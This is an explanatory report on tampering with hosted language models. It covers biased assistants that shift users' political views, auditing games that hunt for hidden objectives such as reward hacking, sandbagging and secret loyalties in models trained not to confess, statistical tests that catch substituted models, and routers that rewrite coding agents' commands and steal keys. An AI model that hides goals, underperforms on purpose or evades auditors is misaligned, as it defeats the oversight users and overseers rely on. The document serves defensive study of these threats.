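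A shocking reply does not prove sabotage either. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had posted online. Even the most popular answers caused some broad misalignment, and the least popular caused more. In tests by Wang and colleagues, human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. They also found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code.

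Earlier training can determine what a later change brings out. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) cites a harmless case, in which fine-tuning on outdated names for birds made a model behave in other ways as if it belonged to the 19th century. The paper's own experiments trained models on documents that associated two behaviours with one character. The link became visible only when later fine-tuning on one behaviour brought out the other. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model may therefore get a behaviour it did not ask for and could not have seen in the original model.

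### Whether users notice a slant

A political slant is a milder change than malice, and more useful to an owner who wants to promote political views. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the United States and randomly assigned each to a liberal, conservative or neutral assistant. All three assistants were GPT-3.5-turbo, and hidden instructions added before each message created the slant. Participants knew they would be talking to an AI model, but not that it might be biased. The instructions worked well. On a standard political questionnaire, the neutral version declined to take a position on 76% of the questions, the conservative one on 6% and the liberal one on none.

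In one task, participants rated their opinions on obscure topics, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve), on a seven-point scale before and after discussing them with an assistant. On topics that conservatives usually support, the odds of a larger shift to the right were about 2.7 times as high for Democrats with the conservative assistant as for Democrats with the neutral one (*e*^0.98, where 0.98 is the regression coefficient). On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative assistant roughly quadrupled those odds for members of both parties.

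The liberal assistant made both Democrats and Republicans less supportive of conservative causes, but it did not raise support for liberal causes any more than the neutral assistant did. The neutral assistant itself moved both parties to the left on those topics, which left the liberal one little room to move them further. A "neutral" assistant can evidently persuade people too, which makes it harder to say what an unaltered service would have told them.

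In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four departments. They showed the assistant their plan, discussed it and then revised it. People whose assistant disagreed with their party made the largest changes.

| Department | Democrats with the conservative assistant | Republicans with the liberal assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 (−9.0 to −2.4) | +5.0 (2.6 to 7.4) |
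| Welfare | −2.7 (−4.7 to −0.8) | +3.4 (1.7 to 5.2) |
| Public safety | +3.0 (0.8 to 5.2) | −6.6 (−9.3 to −3.9) |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 (3.0 to 8.0) | −1.8 (−4.4 to 0.7) |

The figures are average changes from people's own first plans in each department's share of the budget, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. Comparing them with people who had the neutral assistant is a stricter test. On that test, the differences are significant at the 5% level only for education and veterans' services among these Democrats, and only for education and public safety among these Republicans. Even so, a shift of five or six points after a short chat is large for a real city budget.

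Of the participants with a slanted assistant, 54% said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased, which is close to the rate expected if they had guessed yes or no. Those who noticed the bias were swayed about as much as those who didn't. This second result is weaker evidence because the researchers could not randomly assign people to notice, and the groups may have been too small to reveal a modest difference. Participants who said they knew more than most about AI seemed slightly harder to sway, but only on some measures.

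The slant may have been hard to notice because it was mostly in the emphasis. The three assistants used much the same persuasive techniques, such as appeals to values and authority, but the conservative one focused on citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one on fairness and vulnerable residents. An answer can be slanted this way even if every sentence in it is defensible. A tenant would have the same difficulty noticing the slant in an app that mentioned the cost of going to the tribunal more often than the chance of winning.

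People probably resist persuasion better on subjects where they already have firm views, and few tenants have firm views on notice periods. Fisher and colleagues deliberately chose obscure topics, whereas *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) used US defence spending, with a chatbot that secretly argued for more of it. Some participants moved towards higher spending when the chatbot talked about economic stability and national strength, while liberals more often resisted and brought up social welfare or their opposition to war.

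Warning people in advance seems to help more than leaving them to notice for themselves. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) randomly assigned some participants to see a general warning before a conversation with a model that tried to change their minds. One of its studies also told some participants about that particular model's motives. As the title indicates, the warning gave some protection. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested a more pointed message, that ChatGPT is biased against the reader's own party. The message made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to see such a bias, and it made ChatGPT less persuasive.

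The experiments that gave warnings to people at random are better evidence than the comparison between people who noticed and people who didn't. They support announcing changes to the people affected. But false warnings can work too. A landlords' association that couldn't corrupt the housing app might get some of what it wanted by falsely telling tenants that the app was biased.

### Whether auditors find a planted change

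An auditor has more time than a tenant and knows that something may be wrong. Researchers usually test auditors with an auditing game, in which one group plants a behaviour in a model and others, who don't know what it is, try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in March 2025. Their model had a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means pursuing high scores from whatever grades it instead of doing the task as intended, and they trained it further to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

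Three out of four is encouraging, but the result comes from one model with one secret, and people who have learned the answer cannot play again. Auditors did worse in a later game, in which Jordan Taylor and colleagues asked them to identify models that were underperforming on purpose. Access to the models' answers alone was not enough to identify them.

To run many more trials, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They trained versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. They made four models for each behaviour, 56 in all, which differ in how they learned the behaviour and how thoroughly they learned not to confess it. The agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one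 of Anthropic's smaller models. It questions one of the 56 models and then submits ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them describes the hidden behaviour. It investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, more than 11,000 investigations in total.

With conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. It did well on behaviours that appear in ordinary answers, finding a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it found a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. The best tool raised the overall rate to 58.0%. It drops the chat format and has the suspect model continue many different pieces of raw text from a second model. The host or anyone who had downloaded the weights could do this, but an ordinary user of the housing app couldn't, because the app controls the format of everything she sends.

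Another tool made the model under investigation write the user's side of a conversation. With this tool, the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then posed as staff of various AI companies and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the four versions, which it had rarely done with conversation alone. This supports the earlier suggestion that defenders can impersonate a suspected principal, at least when the model reveals whom it favours.

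Tools that read a model's internal activity gave disappointing results. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations, and they lowered success by between three and four points on the models with the most thorough training against confession. One tool, which was meant to make the audited model more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, because models admitted to faults they did not have and the agent wasted time on them. For now, open weights may therefore help auditors less than their supporters hope. Part of the problem was that the agent often neglected good tools or misread their output, and Sheshadri and colleagues think that more capable agents may do better.

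The tools' average success rate depended heavily on how the model had learned its behaviour, ranging from 51.3% for the easiest type of model to 22.2% for the hardest. Nobody knows which type a real saboteur's model would resemble. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, black-box tests mostly missed a hidden loyalty to one politician, while inspecting the training data worked better. An outside auditor can inspect that data only with the help of whoever trained the model, who may be the suspect.

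### How a live service differs

Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behavior, and the agent knows this. The auditor of a live service doesn't know whether a model has been altered, so she has to worry about false accusations. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 hosts run an altered model, and that an auditor catches 58% of them but also wrongly accuses 10% of the honest hosts. She would accuse about 6 hosts correctly and 99 wrongly. A detection rate that looks respectable on a benchmark could therefore be almost useless as grounds for dropping a supplier, unless a second test can separate the two groups.

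Planted changes may also be easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning alters a small part of a model that is fairly easy to interpret, whereas a behaviour that grew gradually during training might leave no such trace. If side effects do increase with model size, experiments on small models understate what careless fine-tuning does to the largest ones.

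The studies of users are short. Fisher and colleagues' participants exchanged about five messages with the assistant, and the researchers measured only the immediate effect. But *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a substantial part of the effect remained about a month after the conversation. The effect might also accumulate in someone who consults the same assistant every day, though she would have more chances to notice. On repeated exposure, Fisher and colleagues cite a study which estimated that the arrival of Fox News in 1996 persuaded 3 to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican.

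AuditBench's agent had no tool for comparing the suspect model with an unaltered copy, but a real auditor may be able to make that comparison. When a developer has published a model's weights, a host's customers can run the published model themselves and use statistical tests to check whether the host's answers could have come from it.

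## Tests of whether hosts serve the model they advertise

A host may change a model without intending to mislead anyone. It may only want to cut costs by using a smaller model or a low-precision copy. If it runs short of chips at a busy hour, it may send some customers to a model with spare capacity. Company policy may lead it to add a system prompt or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that lets the host recognise its own text later). A host may also change a model by mistake. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) mentions hosts that run misconfigured software without realising it.

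Customers can't see which model a host is running. They receive only some text and a model name, both supplied by the host. They can't check the text against a "correct" reply, because a language model draws each word at random from a range of likely ones, so even an honest host will answer the same question differently each time. Asking the model what it is isn't reliable either, because the answer can depend on the system prompt. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) left out that question for this reason when they tested 10 commercial gateways in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, which found silent substitutions. An auditor therefore has to collect many answers and look for a pattern.

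### Comparing two sets of answers

The auditor needs a trusted copy of the model to compare with the endpoint, the address where a host offers that model. For an open-weight model, the published weights provide this copy. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes how to send the same prompts to both, with the same settings, and measure how much the two sets of answers differ.

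Suppose the prompt asks for a coin toss. Language models are poor at producing random results, and each has its own bias. Say the trusted copy answers "heads" 70% of the time and a cheaper substitute 50% of the time. The test measures the difference between them with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It starts from a kernel, a function that scores how similar two answers are. In this example, the score is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. The formula is:

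MMD = (average similarity of two trusted answers) + (average similarity of two endpoint answers) − 2 × (average similarity of one trusted and one endpoint answer)

Two trusted answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two answers from the substitute match with probability 0.5, as do one trusted answer and one from the substitute. The MMD is therefore 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08. If the endpoint ran the same model as the trusted copy, all three probabilities would be equal and the MMD would be zero.

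Two long answers almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues count the positions where both answers have the same token (a word or a piece of one). "The rent is due Monday" and "The rent is due Friday" agree in four positions out of five. With this count as the kernel, an auditor can miss some differences no matter how many answers they collect, but needs far fewer answers to find the common ones than with stricter kernels.

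Even an endpoint that serves the advertised model will rarely score exactly zero on a limited sample. To find out how large a score chance alone can produce, the auditor shuffles all the answers together, splits them into two new sets and recalculates the MMD, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. If the original score is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, she concludes that the endpoint differs from the trusted copy. An endpoint that serves the advertised model will fail this test about one time in 20.

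Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered, using 25 prompts and 250 answers from each of the two models being compared. It detected quantized and watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of trials, but was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It always detected a swap for an unrelated model, and detected swaps between closely related models in Meta's Llama family about 75% of the time.

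### When only some answers come from a substitute

A host may send only some of the requests it receives to a substitute model. Let P be the trusted copy's distribution of answers, R the substitute's, and r the share of requests that go to the substitute. The endpoint's distribution is then (1 − r)P + rR.

The MMD is a squared distance between two averages. For the coin, each average is a pair of numbers, the shares of heads and tails. If μ(P) and μ(R) are the averages for P and R, the endpoint's average is (1 − r)μ(P) + rμ(R), which differs from μ(P) by r(μ(R) − μ(P)). The distance is therefore proportional to r, and the MMD is proportional to r².

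Sampling noise in the distance shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n for n answers. To detect a distance ten times smaller, the auditor must reduce the noise tenfold, which takes a hundred times as many answers. The number of answers she needs therefore grows roughly as 1/r².

| Share of answers from the substitute | "Heads" at the endpoint | Gap from the trusted copy's 70% | Answers needed |
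|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 20 points | 100 |
| 50% | 60% | 10 points | 400 |
| 30% | 64% | 6 points | about 1,100 |
| 10% | 68% | 2 points | 10,000 |
| 1% | 69.8% | 0.2 points | 1,000,000 |

With 100 answers, the typical sampling error in the share of heads is about 4.6 points, so a gap of 20 points is more than four times the error. At r = 0.1 the gap is only 2 points, and it takes 10,000 answers to make it stand out as clearly. (This assumes that the auditor already knows the trusted copy's 70% precisely.)

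A test sensitive enough to find a 2-point gap will also find gaps of that size with innocent causes, such as a slightly different setting. This is a bigger obstacle than expense. The most expensive endpoint that Gao and colleagues tested cost $0.14 to audit with their standard prompts, so an audit a hundred times larger would cost about $14.

Counting unusual answers can take fewer requests than comparing averages. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a test that asks endpoints for coin tosses, digits and other short random strings, and counts "tells", which are answers the trusted copy seldom gives. Suppose the trusted copy never gives a certain kind of answer and the substitute gives it half the time. If the host sends 10% of requests to the substitute, 5% of answers are tells, and 59 requests give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the host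 sends 1%, the same chance takes 598 requests. The number of requests needed grows roughly as 1/r, where r is the share sent to the substitute.

Even the advertised model produces a few tells, so the auditor has to set a threshold. She can also estimate the share of requests that go to the substitute. If tells make up 2% of the trusted copy's answers, 52% of the substitute's and 17% of the endpoint's, the share is (17 − 2)/(52 − 2), or 30%. Zhang, Zhang and Qin estimated the share to within 4 percentage points when the substitute was in their library of known models. When 30% of requests went to the substitute, their test detected it 85% of the time on average, with a 1.7% false-alarm rate. Those detection figures cover only pairs of models that differ enough to produce useful tells.

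### Llama hosts in the summer of 2024

Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial endpoints that nine companies ran for four of Meta's Llama models. To give the hosts some leeway, they counted an endpoint as failing only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights, at the 1% significance level, in at least five of ten repetitions.

Eleven endpoints failed, four of them run by Perplexity, three by Amazon Bedrock, two by Groq, and one each by Fireworks and Replicate. Perplexity's endpoints failed on every set of prompts. Its Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Its answers were also less varied than they should have been. Asked to continue a passage about a book of interviews, it gave the same publisher and year in all three published examples.

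A failed test shows that the answers differ but not why. A lower temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's choices are) would make answers more uniform even if the host ran Meta's weights unmodified. The size of the difference is also a poor guide to the harm. On programming problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between how much two endpoints' answers differed and the gap in their accuracy (R² = 0.39).

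Only two of the nine companies had disclosed techniques that could change the answers. Fireworks said that it reused stored answers to similar questions, and Together.ai said that it quantized models. Together.ai nevertheless passed every test. Percy Liang, one of the paper's three authors, co-founded Together.ai, as the paper discloses. The researchers published their code and a million model answers, so others can check the work. The tests were run more than two years ago, and any of these companies may have changed its set-up since.

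### Using probabilities and ranks

An auditor's work is much easier if the host returns log-probabilities. Before a model draws a token, it calculates a probability for every possible token, and a log-probability is the logarithm of one of these. In the coin example, a single reply would show the 70% or the 50%, whereas ordinary text shows only the result of one toss. If a host sends 10% of requests to a substitute, the auditor needs 29 requests for a 95% chance that at least one reaches it, and the probabilities in that reply should differ from the advertised model's. Differences in hardware and software add a little noise to these numbers, but far less than the random choice of tokens adds to ordinary text.

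However, Zhu and colleagues observe that users rarely get this information, or get it only for the few most likely tokens. Their rank-based uniformity test provides some of the same benefit using only the text of the answers. The auditor sends an ordinary question once to the endpoint and many times to her trusted copy of the model. She then finds the position of each token in the trusted copy's list of likely next tokens, and scores each answer by averaging the logarithms of these positions. If the endpoint's answer scores higher than 37 of 100 trusted answers, its rank is 0.37.

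If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is another draw from the same distribution, so over many questions the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the host uses a different model, its answers will tend to contain words to which the trusted model assigns low probability, and the ranks will bunch towards one end. The test measures how far the ranks are from an even spread.

This test detected changes more often than MMD did with the same number of requests to the endpoint. Zhu and colleagues tried it on quantized models, fine-tuned models, complete replacements, and models with a hidden system prompt that disabled their safeguards. When they applied it to five models on live services, it mostly agreed with the other tests and reacted less to small differences in settings. However, the auditor must generate many answers on her own machine for each one she buys, which few customers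 could do for the largest open-weight models.

In fingerprinting, the auditor sends questions that different models tend to answer differently, then looks for the closest match in a library of known models. A fingerprint can suggest which model replaced the advertised one, while MMD shows only that something differs. But Zhu and colleagues point out that developers usually design fingerprints to survive fine-tuning and changes in deployment, which an auditor wants to detect. They also cite evidence that fingerprints miss quantized copies.

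### Resellers of closed models

An auditor does not have the weights of a closed model, so has to use the developer's own service as the trusted copy. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test what it calls shadow APIs. These services resell access to models such as GPT-5 through their own accounts, including in countries where the developer does not offer it, and do not document the source of that access.

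The researchers found 17 such services by searching the code that accompanies academic papers. They were used in 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Fifteen of the services were run by individuals who gave no verifiable identity, and four of the 17 closed before the study ended, so a scientist who discovers that one of them served the wrong model may have nobody to complain to.

Between September and December 2025, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested three of the services, with eight models on each, for a total of 24 endpoints. Eleven (45.83%) failed the fingerprint check because their answers most closely matched a model other than the one advertised. The answers from three more (12.5%) were closest to the advertised model but still unusually far from it.

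The researchers also ran the check on six endpoints whose real models they knew, to measure its error rates. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints in 3% of trials and missed substitutes in 5%. At a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance cannot explain 11 failures. An MMD test on the same six endpoints had a false-alarm rate of 4.67% and missed 18.67% of substitutions.

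Some of the matches look like fraud. One service charged 9% more than OpenAI's price for GPT-4o mini, but its answers matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. That substitution would be easy to overlook on GPQA, the science test, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.93% and the real GPT-4o mini 44.61%. The gap was wider on a harder mathematics competition, where they scored 3.33% and 14.44% respectively.

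Other matches are harder to explain as a way of saving money. One endpoint sold as GPT-4o mini matched the larger GPT-4o, and one sold as GPT-5 mini matched GPT-5. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, an open-weight model with only 9 billion weights, yet scored just 2 to 8 percentage points below OpenAI's own service on the mathematics competition. A model that small seems unlikely to come that close. The fingerprints were also a poor fit, with distances of about 21 and 24, compared with 13 for the official GPT-5, so the check may have picked the nearest model in its library. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues say that a match supports a claim about the underlying model but does not prove it or establish what the operator intended.

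The fingerprint check missed the most damaging change. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its own fingerprint on all three services, but its accuracy there on questions from the US medical licensing exam was about 37%, compared with 83.82% on Google's service. On a test of legal reasoning, it scored about 40 to 43 percentage points lower than on Google's service. If the firm behind the housing app had bought Gemini from one of these services, a fingerprint check would have reassured the firm even though the legal answers were much worse than it had paid for.

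Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the services ran the real model but switched off or sharply reduced its "thinking" (the private reasoning it writes before answering) to save money. All three services scored almost the same, which is consistent with all of them doing this but could also mean that they shared a supplier. Performance tests cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Safety behaviour also differed. The researchers sent disguised harmful requests and scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1. With one disguise, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.90 on Google's service but about 0.67 on the resellers'. With another, GPT-5 mini's score differed little, at 0.02 on OpenAI's service and 0.04 on one reseller's. A lower score doesn't necessarily mean a model is safer, because it may just be worse at understanding questions, including harmful ones. A safety researcher who tested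 Gemini through these resellers would have published scores that don't describe the model Google sells.

The price an endpoint charged, relative to the official price, did not predict its loss of accuracy. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues say that this refutes the idea that expensive resellers are more reliable, but with only 24 endpoints the analysis could easily have missed a real relationship. They do not extend their findings to the other 14 services. The findings also provide little evidence about established hosts that have contracts with developers.

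Tests that use the developer's service as the trusted copy can show that a reseller's service differs from OpenAI's or Google's, but not that OpenAI or Google is running the model it has announced. A customer can save today's answers and compare them with next month's, as Gao and colleagues suggest. This would reveal a change, but not which version was the announced model. For a closed model without a trusted reference, outsiders can only test whether the service is consistent.

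### Separating substitution from ordinary settings

Honest hosts also choose different temperatures, exclude unlikely words at different points, penalise repetition to different degrees and add their own default system prompts. When Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared pairs of hosts that offered the same model, their test flagged 14 of 15 pairs, so a customer who rejected every host that failed a sensitive comparison would soon have none left. They attribute the result to real differences in precision and in the low-level code that does the arithmetic.

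Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, try to allow for such differences. They reason that a setting shifts all of a host's answers a little, whereas partial substitution adds a few answers that look very odd. Their test has three steps:

1. Run the advertised model's published weights over each answer and measure how surprising its words are, compared with what that model would typically write.
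2. Find the single temperature at which the whole batch looks most normal, which removes most of the shift caused by settings.
3. Count the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising, and flag the endpoint if there are too many.

To set the limit, the researchers generated honest answers under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings. For each combination, they found the count that 95% of honest batches did not exceed, and they used the highest of these counts as the limit. For short answers from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, for example, the limit was 7 out of 200.

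They then tested 26 endpoints that they considered honest, 17 offering Qwen3.8-27B and nine offering Google's Gemma 4 31B. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, and 23 of the endpoints stayed below 1%. If the calibration had not included repetition and similar penalties, which hosts may legitimately apply, the test would have wrongly flagged Qwen's own developer in 26.9% of audits with short answers. The researchers classed endpoints as honest based on their documentation and a short check of their settings, without inspecting the machines. The false-alarm rate would therefore not reveal whether some of these hosts were substituting models in a way the test misses.

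Mei and colleagues measured detection by mixing answers from other models into batches from the advertised model. The table gives the percentage of audits that detected the mixture when the advertised model was Qwen3.8-27B and the answers were long.

| Substitute | 5% of answers, 200 requests | 10%, 200 requests | 25%, 200 requests | 10%, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
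| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside host | 19 | 69 | 98 | 93 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The test easily detected models from another company. The previous release of the same model was much harder to detect, and the difficulty depended on which host was running it. When the developer's own platform served the older release, the test almost never detected it at any of the shares or sample sizes tried. This is a problem because an older release is one of the models a host is most likely to leave running by mistake.

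Across both models and both answer lengths, the test detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases, using 200 requests that cost less than $0.16. On short answers, with the same allowance for legitimate settings, neither MMD nor the rank-based test detected the main substitutes at all. The 1/r² rule roughly predicts this result for MMD, because 200 requests are far too few at r = 0.1. The researchers adapted those two tests to their own conditions, which may not suit them, but MMD did no better in a separate check closer to its original design.

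Any such test requires deciding which changes are legitimate. Mei and colleagues permit some 4-bit copies, and on short answers their test almost never flagged hosts that ran one. A customer who had paid for 16-bit precision might object. The test flagged the one Qwen host that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Zhang, Zhang and Qin deliberately ignore changes to temperature and reasoning effort, arguing that a host that charges by the token does not profit from them. But if a change in reasoning effort caused Gemini's collapse on the three resellers, as suspected, such a change can do more harm than many changes of model.

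### Open alterations and developers' checks

A host that alters a model can avoid being accused of substitution by renaming it. In February 2025 Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of the Chinese company DeepSeek's open-weight model R1. Perplexity had trained it further to answer questions on subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, that the original avoided or answered in line with the Chinese government's position. Perplexity announced the change and published the new weights.

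A test of R1 1776, Perplexity's modified version of DeepSeek's R1, should compare the service with the weights Perplexity published, which anyone with enough computing power can do. An equality test against DeepSeek's weights ought to flag a difference, but only because the model was openly modified. If Perplexity had served R1 1776 under the name "R1", that would have been a substitution, even if users preferred the new answers. Publishing the weights doesn't settle whether the new answers are more accurate or just slanted differently, but it lets outsiders investigate.

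Developers of open-weight models have a reason of their own to check hosts, because users who get poor answers from a badly configured copy tend to blame the model. In 2025, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, published a tool called K2 Vendor Verifier, along with results for named hosts. The verifier compares each host's tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service. A tool call is a structured request from the model to another program, such as a search engine, so software can check whether it is well formed.

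This kind of check suits coding agents, which fail if their tool calls are malformed. It would help the tenant less, since a host could pass it and still serve a model that gives worse advice about rent. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it competes with the hosts it grades. But it knows better than anyone how the model should behave, and a host named in a public table has a reason to fix its mistakes.

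### Changes aimed at a few questions

A host could also change the model's answers only on particular subjects. Suppose the bribed engineer's model behaves normally except when a tenant mentions Harrow Estates. In the arithmetic above, r is then the share of the auditor's questions that set off the change. If she tests with passages from Wikipedia, r is zero, and no number of answers will reveal the change. If one question in 1,000 mentions Harrow, then by the 1/r² rule, a test that would need 100 answers if every question set off the change needs 100 million. If she counted tells instead, she would still need about 3,000 requests, even if every affected answer were unmistakable.

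She would do better to write questions about subjects that someone might want to influence. For the housing app, those are landlords, deadlines and the tribunal. But she has to guess the right subject, and a slant that is mostly emphasis may barely change the words these tests measure.

Detection also depends on how the engineer made the change. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on 1,000 programming examples, then tested it on unrelated Wikipedia passages. Their test detected the change more than half the time, even when the model had been trained on the examples only once. A sentence about Harrow in a system prompt, however, might have no detectable effect until someone asks about Harrow.

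Attestation, a chip's signed statement about its software, could in principle show what a host is running without an auditor having to infer it from the answers. An auditor who has only the answers cannot be sure that the host is responsible if they differ from what the advertised model would produce. If she reaches the endpoint through a router, the router may have chosen another model or altered the returned text.

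## Measurements of routers between users and models

A router can read and alter everything that passes through it because the customer's encrypted connection ends there. When a customer buys directly from a model provider (the developer or host that runs the model), the encrypted connection runs all the way to that provider. A customer using a router enters the router's address instead, and the router decrypts the request, checks the customer's account, chooses a provider and attaches its own key for that provider. It then sends the request over a second encrypted connection and relays the answer. Encryption protects both connections from outsiders, but not from the router. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that routers hold the whole exchange as readable text by design.

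A request may pass through several companies between the user and the model. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post on router security, gives the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller buys from a wholesaler, the wholesaler uses OpenRouter, and OpenRouter picks a host. All four can read and change the text, but the developer chose only the reseller and can't see the others.

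### When the answer is a command

In a chat, a person reads the answer and can ignore it. An agent also receives tool calls, which its software carries out.

Suppose a developer at the housing app asks a coding agent to make a folder for tenants' letters. The model replies "I'll create the folder now" and attaches a command to create "letters". The router changes the folder name in the command to "lettuce" but leaves the reply unchanged. The developer sees nothing wrong in the reply, and her computer creates the "lettuce" folder without an error because the altered command is also valid.

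A router could just as easily change which software the agent installs, and the agent can usually do anything on the machine that the developer can. Most coding agents can ask permission before each command, but many users turn this off to save time. In experiments for *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, none of four popular coding agents resisted commands a router had altered, and extra checks on the customer's side helped only partly.

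### A test of 428 routers

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones to see whether routers do this in practice. They bought access to the paid ones on Taobao, on Xianyu (another Chinese marketplace) and from Shopify stores, and found the free ones in public online communities.

In *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, researchers opened an account with each router and connected a coding agent to it inside a sandbox, an isolated computer where a harmful command can do no damage. They gave the agent ordinary programming tasks, ran every command that came back, and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and programs. A separate analysis agent sorted the suspicious cases into harmless rewriting, possible malice and confirmed malice. The researchers counted a router as inserting code only if it rewrote a command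 to run or install something an attacker controlled.

Nine routers did so, one paid and eight free. Two of the free ones hid it. One did not alter its first 50 requests, and the other acted only when the agent ran commands without asking permission on projects written in Rust or Go.

The researchers also let login keys for Amazon's cloud pass through the routers and watched for anyone using them. Somebody used keys that had passed through 17 of the free routers. Another planted key opened a cryptocurrency wallet holding less than $50, and somebody emptied the wallet after the key passed through a free router. The thief may have been further along the chain than the router the researchers signed up with, but the customer's key is stolen in either case.

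None of the 28 paid routers led to a credential theft, but this is weak evidence that they are safer than the free ones. Thefts followed from 17 of the 400 free routers, or 4.25%, and at that rate there would be about a 30% chance of seeing none among 28. The result for inserted code, one paid router in 28, is just as uncertain. The 28 were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 0.1% and 18%.

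### What the decoys recorded

Liu and colleagues ran two further experiments on how traffic from an apparently harmless router can reach strangers. In the first, they deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that router operators use. Other people used the key to run 100 million tokens through GPT-5.4, and the traffic exposed more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers could not always tell whether the key had been used by a router operator, an unrelated person or a longer chain of resellers.

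In the second test, researchers set up badly secured relays, which are small routers, as decoys on 20 web domains and 20 internet addresses. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. The decoys then became part of working router chains. They carried about 2 billion tokens and 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines, and those sessions exposed 99 credentials.

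The developers behind those sessions had probably never heard of the relays. The researchers could have inserted a command into any of the 440 sessions, and in 401 of them (91%) the agent would have run it without asking for approval. The share may be lower among developers in general, because the sample includes only people whose requests ended up on insecure relays. The researchers kept only summary data and hashes of what they saw.

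### How far the sample reaches

These figures don't cover the large commercial gateways. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* notes that the study mentions OpenRouter and LiteLLM, a widely used router program, only as background. The study also left out corporate and invitation-only routers. Most of the routers it included came from Chinese-language markets, and most of the free ones ran on one of two open-source templates. The resellers in the previous section that swapped in other models came from a similar market.

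Large gateways have known owners, contracts and a lot of revenue to lose, so deliberate tampering is probably less common among them. But the 2% overall rate is neither an estimate nor an upper limit for such companies. It is also a share of routers, not traffic, so a router with three customers counts as much as one with thirty thousand. A single dishonest gateway of OpenRouter's size could affect far more people than these nine routers combined.

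The test would also miss most routers that misbehave rarely. A router that alters one command in 1,000 at random has about a 95% chance of passing a 50-command test. Testing also can't expose a router whose trigger never appears in the test, as with changes aimed only at questions about Harrow Estates. The count of nine is therefore a minimum, even for these 428 routers.

### The takeover of LiteLLM

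Customers can avoid outside routers by running their own with free software such as LiteLLM. Programmers install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, according to the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public catalogue from which Python programs download their components. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI.

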